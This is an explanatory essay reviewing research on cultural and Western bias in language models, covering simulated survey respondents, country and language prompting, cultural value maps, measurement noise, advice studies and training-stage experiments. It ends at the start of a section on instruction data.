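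The simulated votes correlated with the real ones at 0.90 for the 2012 election, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020, which came after GPT-3's training data ended in 2019. These figures are less impressive because the backstories included the person's party and ideology. Among strong partisans, whose vote is easy to predict from their party, the correlation was at least 0.99 in all three elections. Among people who leaned towards neither party, it was 0.31, 0.41 and 0.02. Argyle and colleagues point out that such voters are hard for anyone to predict, but the experiment still mainly shows that GPT-3 could predict a person's vote when the backstory strongly indicated it.

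Argyle and colleagues also used the mixture idea to correct for who writes on the internet. They ask the model how a person with a given backstory would vote, instead of how "people" vote, and repeat this for each backstory in a representative survey. The survey therefore sets the weights, and the model supplies only the answers. In the breakfast example, a researcher would ask separately about groups A and B and weight the answers by population, which gives the true figure of about 60% for rice. Argyle and colleagues say that this depends on the model being right about each group.

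Later work on simulated respondents, which researchers call silicon samples, has had mixed results. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a market research method that turns a model's free-text comments into ratings. The method reproduced how consumers ranked 57 personal-care products, with about 90% of the reliability of asking the same people twice. The paper also cites a review of 25 studies, some of which found good matches while others found misrepresented groups and errors across cultures. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested two ways of generating survey samples with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and both produced samples that differed meaningfully from the human one.

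*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports that chat models can describe a spread of answers but tend to give the same one on almost every call. Asking such a model to answer as one respondent at a time therefore doesn't bring out what it has learned about the others.

### Naming a country

Naming a country is the simplest way to ask a model for a different default, and most people who want one won't write a backstory. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested this with five OpenAI models and ten survey questions that political scientists use to place countries on a map of values. One axis of the map runs from concern with survival to self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values. The researchers first asked each model to answer as "an average human being",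 then as an average human being born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. They measured the distance on the map between the model's answers and those of real people in each place. The table gives some of the distances for GPT-4o.

| | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 107 | 2.42 | 1.57 |
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
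| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |

Naming the country in the prompt brought GPT-4o's answers closer to local opinion in 71% of the places, and for Jordan the match was almost perfect. But GPT-4o's default answers were already very close to Finnish opinion, and asking it to answer as a Finn moved them much further away. A model with an accurate Finnish voice would have stayed close. Perhaps the model exaggerates whatever it associates with a named country, though Tao and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

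The technique extends beyond OpenAI's models. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) found that naming a country also shifts the answers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Prompts optimised by a program did better than handwritten ones in most, but not all, of the settings tested.

A larger study is less encouraging. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) put 63 survey questions to ten models in eleven languages and collected 332,640 responses. The prompt changed the answers, but they still tended to resemble those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. When the researchers asked in English for the perspective of an Indian person, the models' answers correlated at 0.20 with those of Indians and at 0.72 with those of Americans. Asking for an Arab perspective produced a better match with Indian opinion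 (0.57) than asking for an Indian one.

### Speaking as someone, or predicting them

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, show that models' answers depend on how the prompt mentions a country. They gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey for thirteen countries, in the local language. One version of the prompt mentioned no country. The others added "I am from India", "Answer as if you are from India" or "How do you think someone from India would answer?", with the appropriate country each time.

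The researchers scored the gap between a model's answer and the spread of answers in the country on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each prompt reduced the gap, compared with asking in English without naming a country. A negative number means the model's answers moved further from the country's.

| Model | Local language only | User's country | Persona | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
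| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

For three of the four models, asking for a prediction worked best. This fits the finding that chat models can describe a spread of answers that they can't produce by role-play. These models seem to contain more information about other people's opinions than they use when told to adopt those opinions.

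The gains were small, with even the best result closing about a fifth of Gemini's average starting gap of 0.366. Part of the gap could never close, because the researchers compared a single answer with those of a whole population, and people in every country disagree with one another.

Most of the improvement came on a few subjects, above all religion. The models did worse on trust in institutions, where GPT-5.4 predicted far more trust among Indians than Indians report. They also improved least for Britain, Canada and the United States, and Qwen's predictions for all three were less accurate than its default answers. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models handle large, well-known contrasts between countries better than subtle ones. When asked to predict Arab opinion, all four general models gave answers closer to it than their defaults, but the answers from Jais, a model built for Arabic,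 moved further away.

### The language of the prompt

Under the mixture formula, the prompt's language should be the strongest clue to which group's voice the model will use. If group A never writes in Tagalog, a prompt in Tagalog gives group B a weight of 100%. Resck and colleagues give the example of a model that answers with Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish, which suggests that language does select something.

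The language of a prompt is a weak selector of values, though. In Wedgwood and colleagues' test, switching to the local language without naming a country moved three of the four models slightly away from local opinion. *LLMs and Cultural Values* compared how models' answers varied from country to country with how people's answers did. On World Values Survey questions, the average correlation was 0.44 when the prompt was in English and named the culture, and 0.23 when it was in the local language and didn't. Naming the culture in the local language gave 0.38, so adding the local language didn't help. On a second measure, which compares a country's answers across all the questions, the two prompts that named the culture did about equally well, and language alone again did worst.

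*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) used surveys from Egypt and the United States, and reports that both the language of the prompt and the languages in the pretraining corpus affect how closely a model's answers match a population's. This would explain why the prompt's language often fails to select the matching voice. If a model learned a language partly through English, as the evidence on shared representations suggests, a prompt in that language can still get answers that reflect the habits of English speakers.

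Survey questions have fixed options, so Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, looked at longer texts. They asked eleven models to write in sixteen languages about fourteen political topics, such as immigration and AI regulation. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten meant to be neutral. A small classifier learned to tell the passages in favour from those against, then placed the neutral ones on a scale between them. If a model's "neutral" passages on immigration fall closer to its favourable ones in Greek than in Thai, then what it presents as neutral differs between the two languages.

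Language and its interactions accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in this neutral point, the topic alone for 26%, and everything to do with the choice of model for 12%. A user may therefore see a bigger change from switching languages than from switching to another company's model.

Nearly all of the effect in the study came from particular combinations of language and topic, rather than from a fixed lean in each language. A language that pulls the neutral point towards "for" on one topic may pull it towards "against" on another, so a rule such as "answers in Spanish are more conservative" could not correct for the effect. The eleven models shared much the same pattern, and Amayuelas and colleagues could predict any one model's pattern fairly well from the other ten (an average correlation of 0.61).

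The researchers found that the pattern matched known differences in cultural values no better than chance, which weakens the case that each language brings out the opinions of its speakers. The models also all received the same translated phrases, so a slightly slanted translation could have moved all of them in the same direction.

The systematic variation was also only 12% of the total. The other 88% was between passages on the same topic, by the same model, in the same language. It was just as large when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' word choice, so it came from the wording of the request, such as whether it asked for a news article and which aspect of the topic it named. This supports the view that a model has no single position, but it weakens the idea that users can choose a voice, because small details they don't think of as choices have more effect than the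 language they write in.

### Voices that outsiders wrote

Manila is a good clue in the breakfast example because we assumed group B mentions it far more often than group A does. A group's name may be a much worse clue, because its members have little reason to tell one another which group they belong to, just as Americans seldom write that a breakfast is American. If sentences by either group are equally likely to include group B's name, the weights stay at 90% and 10%. Nine in ten sentences that name group B then come from outsiders, so the model learns mostly what outsiders write about it.

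Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested for this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024). They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and asked some to answer as themselves and others to answer as they imagined a member of another group would. They then told four models to take on sixteen identities, and checked whether the models' answers were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations.

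When the question was what it is like to belong to the group, the models resembled the outsiders in 23 of 24 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. One response about immigration, written as if by a person with impaired vision, included an apology for being unable to "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border". This reflects a sighted person's idea of how blindness relates to immigration policy. The researchers didn't find this resemblance to outsiders when people and models judged whether a message was offensive.

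Too little text probably doesn't explain the result for white people, since white Americans write a great deal of it. Wang and colleagues suggest that white people rarely mention being white, so the label turns up mostly when others use it. People with impaired vision are a smaller group, but others often write about them, so that label too is associated with text by people outside the group.

A possible remedy is to prompt with a name instead of a label, since authors' names often appear next to their text and may be a better clue to who wrote it. When the researchers replaced "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the models' answers generally moved closer to those of Black participants, though not all the way and not in every model. Names made less difference for white men and women.

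Models can stereotype nationalities in the same way. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Google's Gemini was asked for a Dutch person's ideal job and described leading bicycle tours past windmills, cheese factories and tulip fields. Meta's Llama several times began with "Comrade" when answering as a Russian. Few Dutch or Russian people write like that about themselves.

### Flattened groups

Even an accurate average can hide disagreement within a group. For each identity and question, Wang and colleagues collected 100 answers from people and 100 from each model. The models' answers were less varied than people's by almost every measure. When the answers were sorted into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. The models' answers about being non-binary repeatedly described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, while some human participants explained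 that they used more than one set of pronouns.

The researchers blame the cross-entropy loss because, they argue, it rewards a model for producing likelier text. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model with the lowest possible loss would give rare answers as often as they appear in the corpus. All four models had also been through some form of post-training, which often narrows a model's output, so the experiment can't separate the effects of post-training from those of pretraining. A lack of text about some cultures may also contribute, since Li and colleagues found that OLMo-7B defaulted to generic foods for cultures that its corpus barely covered.

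Turning up the temperature doesn't restore the missing variety. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 wrote nonsense, and its answers were still less varied in meaning than people's.

A model may also encode a persona without the persona changing the text much. In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) had a small version of Google's Gemma write 270 introductions to academic articles as British or Chinese authors. A classifier could tell the two nationalities apart from the model's internal activity with 97% accuracy, but the researchers found no significant differences in the full texts. The prompts had stated the nationality, so the internal activity may simply have carried that information without affecting how the model wrote.

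### What the prompt leaves out

A clue in the prompt changes the weights only of the writers it helps to distinguish, and the default otherwise remains. Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five open-weight models to answer Tao and colleagues' ten questions as members of 234 occupations. Answers given as auditors and insurance underwriters were more secular, and those given as dancers and librarians were more concerned with self-expression, but most answers stayed in or near the Western part of the map. A person's occupation reveals little about their country, so the models in effect defaulted to Western workers.

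The user therefore has to realise that there is a default, then specify every respect in which it might be wrong. Someone who asks what people usually have for breakfast and reads "cereal" won't think to name another country unless they suspect that the answer is specific to one. Telling the model where they live isn't enough, judging by how little "I am from India" and its equivalents achieved in Wedgwood and colleagues' test. Some users also have less work to do than others, because people who do eat cereal get a suitable answer without specifying anything.

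## Whether models have a Western default, or the tests create it

Comparing a model's answers with survey answers from many countries should show whom its defaults suit best. Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) did this in *Which Humans?* with an OpenAI model they call only "GPT". Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less the model's answers resembled those of its people.

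Sceptics doubt that such results describe the model at all, because rewording a survey question can change a chatbot's answer. A study that uses one wording may therefore attribute a worldview to the model when the wording produced the answers.

### Comparing a model with 65 countries

The World Values Survey has run in waves since 1981. Most of its respondents answer face to face in their own homes, and each national sample is meant to represent all adults in private households. Atari and colleagues used the seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to early 2022, with answers from 94,278 people in 65 countries. They asked GPT the same questions, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and kept 262 items after cleaning the data.

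For each country, they calculated how strongly GPT's answers correlated with people's average answers across these items. They then compared these correlations with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 countries. The resemblance to GPT tended to fall as cultural distance grew, with a correlation of −0.70, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line decline. Cultural distance therefore accounts for about half of the variation (0.70² = 0.49) in how closely GPT's answers match those of different countries.

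The resemblance correlated even more strongly with income per person and with the United Nations' Human Development Index (0.85 for each). On this evidence, "rich" is at least as good a description of the people GPT resembles as "Western" is.

The closest countries after the first two included Canada, New Zealand, Britain and Germany. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the furthest away. But even the closest country's answers may not be similar to GPT's, and on some combinations of questions GPT's answers were unlike those of any national sample.

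Atari and colleagues also gave GPT a task that doesn't ask about values. It asks which two of three words belong together, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard". People in WEIRD societies tend to pair hair with beard, because both belong to one category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because one is used on the other. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. The researchers thought the training text was the most likely reason, but they didn't test this.

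Liu, Kaneko and Chu later found a similar pattern when they compared seven models with people in 64 countries (cited in Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026, *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*). The models matched people in the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland best, and people in Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh worst.

### Placing a model on the cultural map

Tao and colleagues tested prompts that name a country, and they also measured where models fall on the same map of values when the prompt names none. The map's ten questions cover happiness, trust, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political priorities and the qualities children should learn.

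Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the procedure with 88 countries. They first standardised each country's average answers, so that a question with a ten-point scale doesn't count for more than one with two options. A technique called principal component analysis then found the weighted sum of the ten answers that differs most between countries (PC1), and a second sum that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences (PC2). Two formulas convert these sums into positions on the map:

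x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A higher x means more self-expressive values, and a higher y means more secular ones. To place a model, researchers ask it the ten questions and apply the same weights. A model whose first sum is 1.5 has an x of about 3.1. The calculation needs all ten answers, so researchers can't place a model that refuses to answer even one question.

Tao and colleagues tested five OpenAI models, and all five gave answers close to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The researchers attributed this to the training data and called for tests with other models and other wordings, which Nguyen and Ahmad then carried out.

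### How much of a position is noise

Nguyen and Ahmad tested twelve models, six from American companies and the rest from Europe, China and a Saudi-Chinese project. They wrote 30 versions of the instructions that come before each question: ten neutral in tone, ten friendly and ten combative. Within each tone, the wording varied slightly, for example between "an average human being" and "a typical person". To measure the effect of chance alone, they also asked each question ten times with identical wording.

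For each model m and question q, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation, which measures how widely a set of answers varies. The first is for repeated answers to the same prompt, the second is for answers to the 30 versions, and the third is for the average answers of the different models. If the ratio is above 1, the model's own answers vary more than the models typically differ from each other.

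Suppose a model's answers on a ten-point scale vary by 0.4 between repeats and by 0.9 between wordings, and the models differ from one another by 1.0. The ratio is 1.3, so the pair fails. (These numbers are invented.)

Three of the 120 model-question pairs had no ratio because the model refused to answer. Of the other 117 ratios, 49 (42%) were above 1, including 14 above 2. The worst was 5.56. Answers were least reliable on questions about abortion and political priorities.

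| Model | x (self-expression) | y (secular) | Share of its questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 60% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 10% |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 50% |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 50% |
| Llama3.1-8B | none | none | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0% |
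| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 20% |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 90% |
| AceGPT-7B | none | none | 44% |

Changing only the prompt's tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the table. Nguyen and Ahmad call such shifts comparable to the distances between countries. Even a model with good ratios can answer a particular question inconsistently. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an answer different from its first in 25 of the 29 other versions of the prompt.

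These are serious problems for anyone who wants to say exactly where a model stands. They matter much less for the claim that models lean West, because the "signal" in the ratio is the spread between models, not between countries. If every model gave nearly the same Swedish-sounding answer, σ_culture would be close to zero and the ratio would be very large, yet the shared lean would be real. A ratio above 1 means we can't reliably tell the model from other models, but we may still be able to tell it from Nigerians.

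The formula also makes the noise look as large as possible, because it adds the two kinds. If they're independent, they would more usually be combined as √(σ_seed² + σ_prompt²). In the invented example that gives 0.98, and the pair passes.

The lean itself replicated. Under neutral instructions, all ten models with a position on the map were in its self-expressive half, and their average was only 0.39 units from the position that Nguyen and Ahmad took from Tao and colleagues for comparison. Friendly and combative instructions both tended to push models further towards self-expression and secular values.

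If chance decided the side, ten independent models would all fall on a given side about once in a thousand tries. These models aren't independent, so that figure overstates the evidence, but chance is still a poor explanation. The models agree much less on the vertical axis, where their positions range from −1.72 to 3.96.

### Habits of answering

Shared response biases, like random noise, can make a test misleading. If models all tend to pick the first option or the highest number, they could all land on the same side of the map for reasons unrelated to values.

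*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of models' answering habits. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that 43 models tended to choose the answer labelled "A", and that their answers looked increasingly random after a correction for order and labels. Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models personality questionnaires that include statements with opposite meanings. People who agree with one kind of statement tend to disagree with the other (correlations of −0.69 to −0.82), but models that agreed with a statement also tended to agree with its opposite (0.61 to 0.81).

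A tendency to choose high numbers may have affected the cultural map. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and Phi3-Mini all answered 10, the highest possible score, when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable. This tendency would make a model look tolerant on that question but devout when asked how important God is. Three of those four models did land on the traditional side of the map, so we can't rule the tendency out for them. It doesn't explain the models that look both self-expressive and secular.

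In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how much the layout of a survey affects models' answers. They gave five leading models of the time 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They varied only whether the options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model had to reply with a number or with the words. These changes often moved a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

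The researchers then had the models judge pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist versus collectivist. Asking the models to give reasons before rating the letters significantly changed their preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions. So did telling them to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o, when forced to choose, ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they forced a choice, but when they added "no preference" to the options, GPT-4o picked it in every comparison between the eleven countries tested.

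Offering a neutral option in a test may remove a false preference, but it may also hide a weak one. Someone who says they have no preference between tea and coffee may still choose tea nine times out of ten. The version with the neutral option is still the better guide to what users will read, since users seldom forbid a model to be neutral.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, make the same criticism of a popular political quiz. Most earlier studies had forced models to choose one of the quiz's options. The team found that models gave substantively different answers when they did not have to choose, and that their answers also depended on how the researchers forced the choice and on the exact wording. The answers changed again when the models could write at length.

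But letting models answer freely doesn't always weaken a cultural lean. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Kabir and colleagues in which cultural differences became stronger when models didn't have to choose from a list. Khan and colleagues say their own results don't make cultural tests fundamentally invalid.

In *GYROval*, Didenko and colleagues gave twenty models 224 short scenarios, each with two reasonable courses of action. The models chose the more secular or emancipated option about 80% of the time when they judged what somebody else had done, but only 57% of the time when they had to act for a user. A model's score therefore depends heavily on the role the test gives it.

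The ranking of the models was steadier. It correlated at 0.90 on one axis and 0.79 on the other between the English and Russian versions. The correlations between roles were lower, at 0.65 and 0.35, so even a ranking can be unstable. The experiment also kept the options in a fixed order, usually with the secular or emancipated option second. It had no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether any of the models is Western.

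### Models from China, Poland and the Arab world

If the corpus sets the default, models built on Chinese or Arabic text should land elsewhere on the map. All four Chinese models in Nguyen and Ahmad's panel landed on the self-expressive side. Yi-6B was less than 0.1 units from the comparison position for OpenAI's models, though it was the noisiest model in the panel. Alibaba's three Qwen models were spread widely, and their positions didn't change steadily with size.

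The two smaller Qwen models were far more secular than any American or European model in the test. Chinese people are also unusually secular in surveys, so this is roughly what we would expect from models trained on Chinese text. The largest Qwen model, however, doesn't fit the pattern.

These results count against the simple version of the data explanation, in which a model takes on the values of the country that built it. They're weaker evidence about the effect of the training text, because a Chinese company can train on a lot of English, which is about eight times as common as Chinese in Common Crawl, and Alibaba hasn't published Qwen's corpus. Nguyen and Ahmad also asked every question in English, the language in which we'd most expect a Chinese model to sound Western.

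AceGPT, an Arabic model from the Saudi-Chinese project, should have been a better test, because its developers trained it further on Arabic text. But it refused to answer the question about national pride under every version of the prompt, and at times it refused others too. A model can't be placed among countries without all ten answers. Nguyen and Ahmad tried filling the gap with a middling answer, which put AceGPT near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe rather than any in the Middle East or North Africa. They warn that this position depends on an invented answer. AceGPT's refusals don't count against the data explanation, because they don't show that the model would have given Western answers.

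Meta's Llama3.1-8B has no position either, because it always refused the questions about homosexuality and abortion. These gaps fall on the subjects where cultures differ most, because developers train models to be careful with contested subjects. Rewording a question to avoid a refusal can also make it less reliable. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of using the survey's own wording, the question became the least reliable of the ten.

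Czolgowski and Iyasele compared models from three countries more directly. They tested Gemma3-12B from the United States, Bielik-11B from Poland and Qwen3-4B from China on one survey question, in which people rate the importance of God in their lives from 1 to 10. They described 63 kinds of people to each model by country, sex, age and education, and collected 100 answers for each description. They used Slovakia in place of Poland, which was missing from the survey's latest wave.

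The table shows the average distance between a model's answers and the real ones. This distance is how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the real ones, as a share of the largest possible move.

| | United States | Slovakia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B (United States) | 29.3% | 30.6% | 19.9% |
| Bielik-11B (Poland) | 28.8% | 24.9% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (China) | 34.8% | 28.6% | 43.6% |

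No model's answers were closest to those of people in its home country, and the gap between Qwen and Chinese respondents was the largest between any model and any group. More than half of the Chinese respondents chose 1, while Qwen mostly answered 7 or 8. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that human raters had taught Qwen to sound respectful about religion, but have no direct evidence.

The study provides little evidence about defaults because every prompt described a particular person. It also relies on a single question. The paper describes Gemma as answering 7 for nearly everyone, but that is hard to reconcile with the small distance between Gemma's answers and China's, which average 2.8.

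Czolgowski and Iyasele also tried to correct the misfit by training Bielik on typical answers from the five American groups it had matched worst. They used 1,180 answers to questions unrelated to religion. Bielik's distance from those groups on the question about God then fell by about 17%. But its distance from Chinese groups rose by about 50%, and the five groups it matched worst were now all groups of older Chinese people.

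The same treatment, using answers from Chinese people, made Qwen worse even for four of the five groups it was meant to help. A little extra text can evidently change a model's answers, but in this experiment it changed them for everybody.

### Names and foods

Tests that don't ask for opinions avoid some of these problems. Naous and colleagues developed one for Arabic in 2024, and *Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026) summarises the results. The researchers took sentences with a gap that called for something Arab, such as a name or a dish, and checked whether models gave a higher probability to an Arab or a Western answer. Sixteen models, some trained only on Arabic, gave the Western answer a higher probability 40–65% of the time. One likely reason is that Arabic text isn't always about Arab life. Of the common Arabic sources the researchers examined, Arabic Wikipedia had the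 strongest Western slant.

*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to nine Asian languages, including Korean, Urdu and Hindi. Native speakers helped collect 19,530 names, dishes, drinks, places, authors and sports clubs, along with sentences from social media. One Korean sentence translates as "When I go to Korea, I absolutely have to try ___".

For each sentence, the researchers paired each of 50 local items with each of 50 Western ones, making 2,500 pairs, and counted how often the model gave the Western item the higher probability. If it did so in 900 pairs, the score would be 36%. A model that used the sentence's context should score close to zero. The four models they tested mostly scored between 30% and 40%.

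A model that ignored culture altogether would score about 50%, but these models favoured the local item most of the time, so "Western default" isn't quite the right description of what Naous and colleagues call Western bias. Telling the models that the speaker was going to Korea made little difference. Scores were only slightly higher with sentences that would suit any culture, such as "I'm definitely eating ___ today".

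The score can also put long or rare words at a disadvantage, whatever culture they come from, because when the software splits a word into several tokens, the researchers multiply the tokens' probabilities.

*Camellia* gives the data explanation some support that the cultural map doesn't. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72b did better than the American and Canadian models in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The researchers suggest it was trained on more relevant text. They couldn't check this, but they found that models generally did better in a language when their token vocabulary included more of its script. The amount of a script in the vocabulary is a rough sign of how much text in that language the developers used.

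Other parts of the benchmark show no Western favouritism. Llama and Gemma were more likely to label a sentence as negative when it mentioned something Western. In many of the languages, models were also better at picking out local names from a paragraph than Western ones.

### Advice

People ask chatbots for advice far more often than they ask them to fill in a questionnaire. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, a newly married woman wants to keep her career, but her husband and both families expect her to give it up. Others concern an arranged marriage, ageing parents and a manager who is making a mistake.

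The American version of the dilemmas had no country label. For each of nine other countries, the dilemmas came in three versions: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. Two other language models scored each of the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata compared the scores with World Values Survey benchmarks on related subjects, such as divorce, religion and respect for authority.

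On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the benchmark. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, and was 0.82 for India. By topic, it was largest for women's careers and arranged marriage. The models were slightly too deferential only when the user wanted to challenge a manager.

Japan was the exception, with advice 0.43 points *less* individualist than the Japanese benchmark. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models rely on an outdated stereotype of Japan as a group-minded society. Naming Japan did lower the scores, from 3.90 for a Japanese prompt that named no country to 3.50 for an English prompt that named Japan, but naming Mexico had a similar effect.

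A simpler explanation is that Japan's benchmark is very high. On four of the ten dilemmas it is exactly 5, the top of the scale, so no advice could have counted as too individualist. Nigeria's benchmark is 1 on two dilemmas, where no advice could have counted as too collectivist. A model that gave everyone the same moderately individualist advice would also seem too individualist for Nigeria and not individualist enough for Japan.

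The benchmarks are also doubtful. According to the paper, a value of 1 or 5 means that a country's average is at the end of the survey's scale, which would require practically everyone there to have given the same extreme answer. It seems more likely that the calculation stretched the scale to fit the countries, in which case 0.76 isn't a true distance between advice and opinion.

There are other reasons for caution. The two judges agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.58), and they may share the lean they were supposed to detect. The model can also tell from the dilemmas what the user wants. Somebody who writes "I do not want to give up my career" may get a sympathetic answer from a friend in Lagos too, whatever most Nigerians think about working wives. Whether sympathy is the wrong response is a separate, normative question.

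The comparison between countries is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the benchmarks. The advice averaged about 4.2 for Germans and Americans, 3.9 for Nigerians and 3.0 for Indians. The models adjusted their advice a lot for Indians but only a little for Nigerians, and it stayed on the individualist side of the scale for everyone except Indians.

### A direction more than a place

Models' survey answers and their advice both lean towards self-expression and personal choice, and the two kinds of test share few weaknesses. A tendency to pick option "A" or high numbers can distort survey answers, but not a page of advice about an arranged marriage. A lenient judge can distort only the ratings of the advice. The agreement between the two is the best reason to think that the lean comes from the models rather than the tests.

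Models also adjust too little to context, both in the tests of advice and in those with names and foods. A sentence about a trip to Korea hardly changed which dishes a model predicted, and Nigerians got nearly the same advice as Americans. A survey that gives no context can't detect this fault, which may matter more to users than what a model's default is.

There is weaker evidence that models share the outlook of a particular Western country. GPT was an outlier among the countries in Atari and colleagues' data, although the countries closest to it were mostly Western. In the advice study, the answers to Americans averaged 4.23, well above the American benchmark of 3.52, though that comparison has the same problem of scale. Models can fairly be called Western in how they differ from the world's average, but they did not reproduce any population's answers in the tests covered here.

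These tests also don't settle whether the corpus is responsible. Qwen's good results with Chinese, Japanese and Korean names suggest that the corpus matters, but its answers about God suggest that something else can override the corpus's influence. Almost all of the models had been through post-training, so their answers mix the effects of pretraining and post-training.

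## At which stage of training the bias enters

To separate the effects of the corpus from those of post-training, researchers have to compare a model before and after a training stage, or change one stage and keep the others the same. Several groups have done this, and their conclusions look contradictory. Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers who want less biased models must intervene during pretraining, while Bladon and Bent conclude that a model's preferences between countries come from post-training.

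### Stereotypes across 780 checkpoints

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as it trains. Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 of them, mostly from two open model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia. For OLMo 2, they could follow one model from the start of pretraining to the finished chat model. They used sentence pairs such as the one about lazy and diligent Italians, and their score is the share of pairs in which a model assigns the stereotype a higher probability, so 50% is neutral.

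In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the score rose most sharply during the first 130,000 training steps, about 6.8% of pretraining, as the model was acquiring a basic command of English. The score then stayed roughly level through the rest of pretraining and post-training, with small shifts in some types of bias.

The correlation between a model's stereotypes and the word associations in its corpus (measured by pointwise mutual information) also appeared early. It was absent in untrained models but consistently significant from step 2,000 onwards. This makes sense if stereotypes are common word patterns, because a model can learn a frequent pattern from a small part of a corpus.

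Post-training might still have changed how the models work inside. To check, the researchers added random noise to a model's internal representation of "Italy", which removes the cue for the stereotype. They then restored the original activity at one place in the network at a time and measured how much of the preference for "lazy" came back:

recovery = (restored − noisy) / (original − noisy)

In an invented example, the preference is 0.20 originally, 0.05 with the noise and 0.14 after activity is restored at one place. Restoring that place recovers 0.09 of the lost 0.15, or 60%. In three model families, the base and chat versions recovered the preference at similar places. Activity copied from the base model into the chat model restored the preference about as well as the chat model's own activity did, and copying from chat to base was similarly effective. The chat models apparently still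 relied on representations from pretraining. The strength of the preference changed modestly and in no consistent direction. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

No model in the study had more than 13 billion parameters, and the noise experiment used models of 1 to 1.5 billion. A more serious limit is that the score measures the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, which users never see. A chat model could still assign a high probability to "lazy" after "Italy is known for being full of" but decline to generalise when a user asks about Italians. Yahia and colleagues also tried a question-answering test, but the early checkpoints often couldn't produce a valid answer.

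An early rise in a model's bias score also doesn't prove that the bias is hard to change later. The score may level off simply because the model trains on much the same mixture of text throughout pretraining.

### Swapping the instruction data

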